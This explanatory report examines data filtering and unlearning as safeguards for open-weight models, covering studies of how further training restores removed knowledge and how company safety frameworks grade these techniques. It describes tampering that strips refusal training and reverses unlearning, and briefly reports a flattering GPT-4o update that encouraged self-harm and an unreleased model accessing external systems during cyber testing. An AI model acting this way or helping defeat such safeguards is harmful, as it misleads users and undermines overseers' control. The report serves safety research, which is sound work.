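# Knowledge removal as a safeguard in AI safety frameworks and open-weight release decisions

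## What is knowledge removal, and why does it matter for open-weight models?

Knowledge removal means leaving an AI model without certain hazardous knowledge, mostly knowledge that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers attempt it in two ways. Data filtering takes the hazardous material out of the training data, while unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. Refusal training, the more familiar approach, teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in the model.

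Knowledge removal matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has many ways to stop misuse, but it loses nearly all of them when it publishes the weights. Knowledge removal is one of the few protections that are released with the model, so companies and governments have to decide how far to rely on it.

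### What releasing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model has learned. Most people reach the strongest models through a website or a programming interface, so every request passes through the developer's servers. An open-weight release hands over the file itself. It usually falls short of open source in the full sense, because the developer keeps back the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Chinese model developer Z.AI.)

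*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties, drawn from earlier work, that distinguish open-weight models: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run locally, no way to rescind access, and no way to monitor or moderate use. The first three are why people want open weights. Researchers can study a model's internals, organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own premises, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt the model themselves. The same freedom leaves developers unable to recall a model or oversee its use.

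Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, as a comparison of two OpenAI releases shows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because taking down the download page would not stop people from using the copies they already have.

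Anyone with the weights can also train the model further. A hospital might do this to make the model better at handling medical notes, while someone else might do it to remove the model's safeguards, which researchers call tampering. A single altered copy can then spread to people who could not have made it themselves.

### Which safeguards survive release

A developer that hosts its model normally combines several defences. Refusal training changes the model itself, using examples of good refusals and ratings of its answers. Input and output filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's request and the model's reply and block what looks dangerous. Account checks establish who the user is. The developer also monitors use over time for suspicious patterns, such as repeated probing of one sensitive topic. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes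 training against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), classifiers around the model, and more cautious refusals for users the company has flagged as high risk.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts these measures by where they act. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* separates safeguards inside the model from "scaffolding" around it and from procedures such as audits and staged release. Where a safeguard acts largely determines what happens to it when the model's weights are published.

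| Safeguard | Where it acts | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Travels with the model, but further training can undo it |
| Input and output filters | In software around the model | Whoever runs the model can leave them out |
| Account checks | At the developer's point of access | Lost, unless a download site runs its own |
| Usage monitoring | On the developer's servers | Lost for every copy that runs elsewhere |
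| Patching and withdrawal | On the developer's servers | The developer can publish a new version but cannot replace old copies |
| Data filtering | In the training data, and so in what the model learns | Travels with the model |
| Unlearning | In the weights | Travels with the model, but may hide knowledge without removing it |

After release, filters still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and other companies can build them into products, but they do not stop a determined person. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described the developer's options to monitor and patch a model, control access to it, and withdraw it as "lost permanently" on release. Audits and staged release help a developer decide whether to publish a model, but they don't restrict copies that are already out.

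Refusal training is the one standard safeguard that stays with a model when its weights are released, but it is fragile. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can undo it, and that people who adapt a model for harmless purposes sometimes weaken it by accident. This fragility has led to interest in models that lack dangerous knowledge.

### How data filtering and unlearning work

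Filtering training data means checking hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this for biology, using a two-stage filter. A keyword search first checks every document against a list of technical terms. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the main training set, stay in without further checks. A small text classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then scores the rest, and the filter removes any that score above a set threshold. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the model.

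The hard part is deciding how strictly to filter. Without the classifier, the filter removes every document with enough listed terms, including harmless biology. A looser setting lets hazardous text through. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes this as a dual-use problem, since the pathogen research that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen.

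A developer must also choose a filter before training begins, and may learn that it failed only at the end of a long and expensive run. This makes unlearning appealing. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) presents it as the alternative when filtering is difficult and retraining is too expensive. The developer assembles a "forget set", text that represents the unwanted knowledge, and adjusts the model until it performs badly on that subject but as well as before on others. Successful unlearning should remove the knowledge from the model, whereas refusal training only teaches the model not to reveal it.

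Some newer methods fall between the two. Because it is difficult to label so much text accurately, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses ways to steer hazardous knowledge into a designated part of the weights during training. *DETER* (2026) combines ordinary filtering with active suppression of a topic during training.

### Why missing knowledge might outlast a trained refusal

A model gains most of its core knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, when it processes an enormous body of general text. Refusal training comes later. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 study quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, concluded that later training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, repeats this account of safety training. *Robust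 LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) likewise describes common safety training as a minimal change to the weights that hides dangerous knowledge.

If that account is right, someone who gets past a model's refusals can use the capability intact. If the knowledge has been removed instead, that person must first obtain accurate material and supply it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that finding good material would be a greater obstacle than getting enough computing power.

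Tse and colleagues write that a capability the model never learned "cannot be reactivated by a downstream user". That is true, but the protection is limited because a user can still try to teach the model what it lacks. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training on enough data defeats any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the effort onerous. Experiments have to establish how much effort knowledge removal adds, and for which users, though in results so far filtering does much better on this measure than safeguards that developers add after training.

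The case for unlearning is weaker than the case for filtering. Both aim to leave the model without hazardous knowledge, but unlearning is applied after the model has learned the material, so like other safeguards added at that stage, it may only hide the knowledge. Tse and colleagues conclude that existing techniques have tended to obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. It is therefore unsafe to assume that evidence about filtering applies to unlearning, even where a policy document puts both under one heading.

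Even when removal succeeds, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user supplies or a search tool retrieves. A developer can control the search tool for a model it hosts, but nobody can do so once a model has been downloaded. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that dangerous capabilities may emerge from combinations of harmless-looking data, and Casper and colleagues list the extent of that effect as an open problem.

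The argument for knowledge removal is also stronger for some harms than for others. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that it suits precise scientific facts that appear in a small share of documents. General tendencies such as toxicity are poor targets, because a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact. Computer security is also difficult, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. These differences probably explain why discussion of knowledge removal centres on biology and chemistry.

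### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and reducing those it finds. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must put stronger safeguards in place before deployment. To set a threshold, the developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and defines the ability that would make the contribution serious. It then tests its models for that ability.

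OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR quotes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is a typical example. A model reaches it by giving "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, people with only basic training in a relevant technical field, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The threshold therefore measures uplift, the amount by which a model raises someone's ability to cause harm. Helping experts with highly dangerous new agents falls under a higher threshold, "Critical". The danger also depends on access to laboratories and materials, which OpenAI's June 2025 post *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says is still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

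At "High", OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model externally. It also requires security controls. In these frameworks, a main purpose of such controls is to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights, which is hard to reconcile with publishing them.

Closed models now routinely reach this level. In August 2026, OpenAI was treating the GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biology and chemistry, including the default model for free ChatGPT users. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute analysis that put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The lag in biology may differ, but if it is roughly similar, developers of open-weight models face the threshold now.

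Knowledge removal can serve two purposes in a safety framework. It can keep a model below the threshold at which safeguards are required, or it can count as a safeguard for a model that would otherwise be above that threshold. In risk managers' terms, the first use lowers inherent risk, which is judged before counting safeguards, and the second lowers residual risk, which remains afterwards. In either case, a low score on the unmodified model is weak evidence that releasing its weights is safe, because other people will modify it. OpenAI therefore gives further training as an example of what its capability tests should include if it plans to release a model's weights.

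Some developers and researchers prefer to assess marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This can lead to a different conclusion than a threshold with a fixed baseline. A model might give novices far more help than the tools of 2021 did, yet add little risk if people can already download equally capable models. The same report cautions that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

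### What "accepted as a safeguard" can mean

Accepting knowledge removal as a safeguard can involve very different commitments in a company framework, a government guideline and a legal code, so this report distinguishes four grades of acceptance.

- Silence: the document does not mention data filtering or unlearning. A developer may still be able to argue for them under general wording about mitigations.
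- Mention: the document names the technique as an example of a mitigation and attaches no particular value to it.
- Credit: the developer may count the technique towards a lower assessment of risk, on condition that it shows evidence of the effect.
- Sufficiency: the technique, if it works well enough, is by itself adequate grounds for releasing the weights of a model that would otherwise be over the threshold.

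In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that all its member companies' frameworks mentioned refusal training, but only some mentioned data filtering and targeted unlearning. It also classed unlearning as experimental. These findings cover only what the companies had written down, and the Forum expressly made no claim about which combination of safeguards works best.

Whether a framework treats knowledge removal as a sufficient safeguard or only a partial one matters far more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The developer of a hosted model can use monitoring, account checks and output filters to cover the remaining risk. After a public release, those safeguards are gone or optional. A framework that treats knowledge removal as only a partial safeguard may therefore leave the developer of an above-threshold model with no permitted way to publish its weights.

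## How well does knowledge removal hold up once weights are public?

Data filtering holds up much better than unlearning. When researchers train an unlearned model a little further, most of the missing knowledge usually comes back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject. How long that takes is much less certain. In one study, filtered models resisted further training on 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but in another, a filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after about 100,000. The studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. The models are also small by current standards, and several experiments removed a harmless subject as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

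### How researchers test for missing knowledge

Researchers can't publish a test made of real weapons instructions, so they use proxies. The most common is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with an unlearning method. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The biology questions cover facts that are fairly harmless but close to what a weapons maker would need. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25 per cent.

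A model can score above chance on multiple-choice questions by guessing cleverly. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, so they made two stricter versions of the test. One drops every question that other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other hides the list of options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Without such corrections, a model might seem to regain knowledge after further training when it has only become better at guessing.

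Very small models cannot answer questions like these. Studies that use such models remove an ordinary subject such as medicine and measure loss, which is how badly the model predicts text on that subject. Loss gives a clear signal even for tiny models, but it is a weaker measure of danger, since a model can get better at predicting medical text without becoming very useful to a doctor.

Researchers measure durability by training the model further on the missing subject and recording how much text it takes to match an unfiltered model. They count either tokens or training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text.

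### What filtering achieves before anyone modifies the model

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the keyword screen and classifier described above. They compared two filters. The stronger filter used only keywords and discarded 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training set and 9.4 per cent in a final phase of higher-quality text. The weaker filter also used the classifier in the final phase, which cut the share discarded there to about 5 per cent.

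Filtering lowered scores to roughly chance on the biology test without answer options. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge outside biology. On the multiple-choice version, however, filtering was less effective than circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Filtering therefore has a clear advantage over safeguards that a developer adds later only when someone has tampered with the model.

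Anthropic's reported 33 per cent reduction in hazardous knowledge is weaker evidence than it sounds. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models with and without the flagged documents. Their best filter lowered accuracy on the WMDP benchmark from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent without a significant drop on general tests. The 33 per cent figure expresses that decline as a share of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin above chance. The effect is real, but the model had little hazardous knowledge to lose. They also left further training for future work, so the study cannot show how well the safeguard would hold up in an open-weight release.

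The same study shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. The most accurate classifier on the team's test documents was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over the whole training set. When the researchers used it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic documents they had used to test the classifiers.

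Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a harmless article may contain a dangerous passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead removed individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Their largest token-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

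Their method also worked better with refusal training, which a developer would probably use alongside it. After the researchers trained the models to decline medical questions, the best token-filtered model declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

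Li and colleagues published WMDP with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It adjusts a trained model so that hazardous text produces internal activity close to random noise, while other text produces the same activity as before. RMU takes little compute and does little harm to general ability, and researchers still use it as the standard comparison for newer methods.

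Later tests indicate that RMU and similar methods mostly hide knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy for every method tested, including RMU. This result applies to knowledge learned in pretraining and to models whose other abilities remained largely intact after unlearning. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined two 7-billion-parameter models and concluded that unlearning had changed how they retrieved knowledge without fully erasing it.

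*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that training unlearned models on general web text restored their performance on hazardous biology to about its original level, in most cases within 100 training steps. General web text is unlikely to have taught the models so much specialised biology so quickly, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

A user could therefore undo unlearning by accident, as can happen with refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking too, but did not increase hazardous knowledge in the models they had trained on filtered data.

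Developers of unlearning methods often report much better durability than outsiders find. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack similar defences, the best last for several hundred training steps. Methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer's own durability figure is therefore weak evidence until someone else has tried to break the safeguard.

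One promising way to make unlearning last is to train a new model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns the old one's behaviour without the knowledge hidden in its weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025) that did this with models of up to 500 million parameters and tested them for up to 500 steps. But imitation requires another large training run, which unlearning was meant to avoid.

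### How much longer filtering lasts

The strongest evidence for filtering is still the tampering test in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology text related to the missing knowledge, over about 10,000 steps. The models substantially resisted this training throughout, and the researchers estimate they were more than ten times as durable as models with safeguards added after training. The test ended at about 10,000 steps, so it does not show when the safeguard would have failed completely.

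The researchers say that this is not very much training. Anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Any serious barrier therefore probably comes from the scarcity of suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect genuinely dangerous material to require scarcer expertise. However, nobody has established how much of this material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

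Other studies found a smaller advantage for filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes an attempt to remove biology knowledge from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered one. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one that also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. Rathi and Radford found that their largest document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much further training as a model treated with RMU. Their best form of token filtering raised that to 13 times.

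*DETER* has the least favourable figures. A filtered model of about 1 billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used in a test their models resisted.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ so much. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specialised questions, while the *DETER* team tested how well it predicted medical prose, and a model can probably pick up the style and common vocabulary of medical papers quickly. The *DETER* team also tuned its attack separately for each model, and a small unfiltered model is not hard to match because it knows little medicine. The results don't show that 100,000 tokens could turn a filtered model into a weapons adviser, and the figure of 300 million tokens is not a general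 property of filtering.

| Study | Model size and missing subject | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters; biology related to weapons | Filtering resisted throughout a test of 305 million tokens |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million; biology | Matched an unfiltered model after 13 million tokens with RMU, 85–92 million with filtering |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion; medicine | Document filtering lasted 1.5 times as long as RMU, the best token filtering 13 times |
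| *DETER* | 1 billion; medicine | Matched an unfiltered model after 0.1 million tokens with filtering, 2.1 million with added suppression |
| Chen and colleagues | Size not published; weapons knowledge | Not tested |

### Can developers make removal more durable?

The method in *DETER* supplements filtering by adjusting the model at regular intervals during pretraining so that it predicts some of the discarded documents worse. At 1 billion parameters, this raised the further training needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much, with almost no effect on general ability. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised it only to 0.15 million, so the timing of the intervention seems to matter a great deal. The benefit was also larger in bigger models. At 113 million parameters, the same suppression only tripled the further training needed. Even so, 2.09 million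 tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the text the model was originally trained on.

Another approach trains the model on hazardous text but confines what it learns from that text to parts the developer can delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* sets aside a small share of the network for the unwanted subject. Documents flagged as biology adjust only that share, which the developer sets to zero after training. In the Wikipedia experiment, the resulting model withstood 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, as many as the model trained with the stricter filter, and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. Training was about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient.

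The main attraction of this approach is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once one part of the network has learned about biology from flagged documents, training on unflagged biology documents mostly updates the same part, so when the developer deletes that part, what the model learned from the unflagged documents is removed too. With an ordinary filter, the model keeps what it learns from any documents the filter missed.

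*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. The 800-million-parameter model performed about as well as five separately filtered models, but needed only roughly as much training as one of them. With half the training data unlabelled, a filtered model learned the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does 85 per cent of the way through training, while the modular model learned them as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through. Training each model on about half a million tokens of text on the missing subject mostly reversed a standard unlearning method, but the modular model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered one.

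A developer could keep the full version of such a model for vetted customers and publish a version without the hazardous modules. Roland and colleagues suggest this for open-weight releases, but they do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which divide their work among many smaller networks.

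### Knowledge that users supply

O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models use hazardous information that someone gives them. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this in an unmodified model, which suggests that filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no safeguard or combination of safeguards worked once the researchers both supplied the text and trained the model further. Casper and colleagues say there is still no tamper-resistant defence against this kind of use.

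People disagree about how much it matters that a model can use a search tool to find knowledge that was removed from it. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a user who can find a paper with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model probably adds little. This seems right when the question has a one-line answer. It is less convincing when the user doesn't know what to look for, or can't tell a reliable paper from a poor one, and would rely on the model for those judgements.

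A filtered model might be bad at those judgements too. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web for specialist answers more effectively than other people, and that the same may hold for models. If so, filtering would keep some of its value even when the model has a search tool. When their review appeared in August 2026, they knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test is probably the most important missing experiment for open-weight policy.

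Rathi and Radford add that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, giving monitoring software more chances to detect this. This is a good argument for filtering hosted models, but it does not apply to downloaded ones.

### Knowledge that a model could pick up or work out

Filters miss some of the text they are meant to remove, and language models can learn from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from short passages in its English training documents. In their own experiments, filtering became much less effective when they deliberately mislabelled a small additional share of tokens. A developer can compensate by removing anything remotely suspicious, but that makes the model worse at other tasks.

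Hazardous documents that a filter misses may matter more in larger models, which need fewer examples to learn something. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research on poisoned training data, in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a filter that misses one hazardous document in a hundred will become less adequate as training sets grow, because it will miss more documents in total. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. That study examined low-quality data in general, not hazardous knowledge, but it gives another reason to expect large models to learn from the documents a filter misses.

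A harder problem is that a model might work out dangerous conclusions from permitted science. Filters look for text about hazardous subjects, but text about other subjects may also contribute to a hazardous ability. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models can combine separate facts into general knowledge that no single document states.

The experiments so far would probably not reveal whether a filtered model could help someone who already had some of the missing facts. WMDP tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly measure biological weapons capability, which may also depend on using tools and interpreting images. A model could fail every question about a particular virus and still be good at planning experiments, correcting a user's mistakes or reasoning from general microbiology. Low scores after filtering show that the model lacks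 certain facts, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be useless to such a person.

### How much legitimate science goes too

When researchers say that filtering does not harm general ability, they usually mean ability outside the filtered field. The side effects fall mainly on neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*, filtering medicine out of a 1-billion-parameter model's training data raised its error on biology questions by 0.44 on the study's scale, compared with 0.03 on other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but not in other sciences. Chen and colleagues likewise found that an overly strict filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, although one setting caused no significant loss.

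Part of this damage comes from imprecise filters. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they regard building better classifiers as an achievable engineering task.

Even with better classifiers, developers would have to trade durability against usefulness. Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering builds more durable safeguards when it covers a whole scientific or engineering domain than when it targets a niche topic. Removing only a few dangerous techniques from virology is therefore likely to be less durable than filtering out the whole field. But the broader filter would make the model less useful to vaccine researchers and hospitals, who have some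 of the best reasons to want open weights. The developer of a hosted model can give them a fuller version under supervision, whereas publishing the weights of a fuller version would make it available to everyone.

### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

The largest models in the openly documented experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training once their unfiltered model could answer half the standard WMDP biology questions, and they did not train any of the models to follow instructions. Their models were therefore weaker than other open models of the same size.

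One encouraging result is that filtering leaves a bigger gap in larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found it up to 5 billion, though with only one training run at each of the largest sizes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in protein models. Roland and colleagues plausibly suggest that a small model's skill in any subject comes mostly from general language, which filtering leaves alone, while a larger model gains more from the specialist text that filtering removes.

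The evidence conflicts on whether a bigger gap takes longer to close. When Roland and colleagues gave every model the same half a million tokens of further training, the larger filtered models resisted better, but those tokens were a smaller fraction of the larger models' original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training to catch up, as a proportion of their original training. In *DETER*, the number of tokens needed also fell slightly, from 130,000 at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at 1 billion.

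Rathi and Radford warn that the favourable trend could eventually reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or a search tool supplies. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues still listed frontier scale among the things they had not verified.

Companies with the money to run those experiments have published little. Stella Biderman, who proposed the *Deep Ignorance* project, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the work is too expensive for most academic and non-profit groups. She said the large laboratories could do it but keep their pretraining methods secret for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright.

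The little public evidence is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, and Casper and colleagues report that a later test found the filter ineffective. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that this is hard to reconcile with the positive results elsewhere. The way OpenAI built its filter may explain the difference, but outsiders cannot easily check, because developers' published model descriptions often omit how much data they removed.

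## Do developers' safety frameworks count knowledge removal as a safeguard?

Most frameworks give knowledge removal little or no explicit weight. OpenAI comes closest to counting it. Its framework lists unlearning and data filtering among the safeguards that could help justify deploying a dangerous model, but only as examples. Amazon mentions a review of training data. Google, Anthropic and Meta name other protections, which mostly control how a model behaves or who can use it. None of the five developers promises to remove weapons knowledge from its models, or says that doing so would be enough to justify releasing a model above a capability threshold.

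Filtering can still affect decisions under a framework that does not mention it, because a filtered model may score below the threshold at which the developer must justify its safeguards.

### What the companies list

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describe each company's protections against misuse. METR quotes Amazon's protections in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These documents change often. METR's December 2025 comparison covers version 3.0 of Google's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's. By July 2026, Google had moved to version 3.1 and Anthropic, after a complete rewrite, to version 3.4. Meta has since replaced the framework that METR compared.

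| Company | Protections listed against misuse | Grade for knowledge removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refusal training, unlearning or data filtering, resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring, identity checks | Credit, but only as an example |
| Amazon | "Training Data Safeguards" among other measures | Mention |
| Google | Safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection, user verification, bug bounties | Silence |
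| Anthropic | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties, threat intelligence, security controls | Silence |
| Meta | Refusal training, systems that block high-risk answers | Silence |

The grades apply to these lists, mainly the parts about chemical and biological weapons. A company may say more elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, each publish a second framework to meet new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses rules in California and the European Union, although OpenAI (2026) still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California, which also covers chemical and biological threats.

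Under its "Training Data Safeguards", Amazon reviews data to find and redact material that could cause unsafe behaviour. That might include weapons knowledge, but the description would fit a filter for abusive text equally well. Amazon also describes its safety measures as a way to "prevent elicitation of the critical capability", which suggests that the model has the capability but does not display it.

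Microsoft stresses refusals and monitoring in the passages METR quotes, and xAI limits how often its models may answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry. METR quotes only parts of each framework, so either company may mention filtering elsewhere in its own.

### How OpenAI would count it

To show that a model at its "High" threshold has sufficient safeguards against misuse, OpenAI can establish that at least one of three claims covers each plausible route to harm:

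- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model.
- Usage monitoring: the company can catch misuse before the harm grows too large.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access will not use the model to cause severe harm.

An appendix gives examples of safeguards that could support each claim. Under robustness, OpenAI lists unlearning or data filtering "to erase specific risk-enabling knowledge", alongside refusal training and techniques that alter a model's internal processing while it runs. The company is supposed to decide how to measure the effectiveness of each safeguard it chooses and set a level the safeguard must reach. Staff record the results in a Safeguards Report, which an internal advisory group reviews before OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

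This process gets the grade "credit" because OpenAI could count knowledge removal towards a robustness claim if it had evidence that the removal worked. But OpenAI does not commit to using it, and warns that the examples are not a definitive list and that many of the techniques need further research.

The wording also allows a single claim to cover a route to harm, so in principle a very effective filter could support the whole case for a deployment. OpenAI would have little reason to rely on one safeguard for a hosted model, which it can also monitor, but the case for a downloadable model would depend nearly entirely on robustness.

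OpenAI puts unlearning and data filtering in the same entry, although filtering has lasted much longer in experiments. The company could therefore meet the description with an unlearning method that only hides knowledge, unless its tests were good enough to show that the knowledge was still there.

The robustness tests OpenAI suggests were probably chosen with refusals in mind. They include red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, counts of known jailbreaks, and rewards for outsiders who find new ones. Red-teaming could be adapted to knowledge removal, since OpenAI proposes to measure success against the resources testers use. That could show how much effort it takes to give a filtered model the missing ability. The other tests mostly show whether someone can use prompts to get around a model's refusals.

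In its list of changes, OpenAI also rejects the "flawed approach" of repeating capability tests on a model after adding safeguards. The objection makes sense for refusal training, because a model that declines every question will score badly while keeping all its knowledge. It makes less sense for filtering, where repeating the tests with refusals switched off is the obvious first check on whether the filter worked, even though further training might later undo the result. OpenAI can still choose such a test for a particular safeguard, but its examples do not include one.

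The list may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

### What Google, Anthropic and Meta rely on

Google sets "critical capability levels" for severe risks and, since version 3.1, lower "tracked capability levels" for significant ones. When a model reaches either level for misuse, the company develops a suite of safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. The framework lists safeguards only as examples and cites a technical paper for more detail, so Google could add filtering without changing the framework. However, its example of good evidence is a refusal rate and a degree of jailbreak resistance that together make it unlikely that anyone will bypass the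 safeguards.

Google mentions reviewing training data as a security measure, to detect tampering by insiders or outside attackers. This is a different task from finding accurate biology that the model should not learn. Google also warns that releasing a model's weights may let people remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model", a phrase that fits refusal training better than data filtering.

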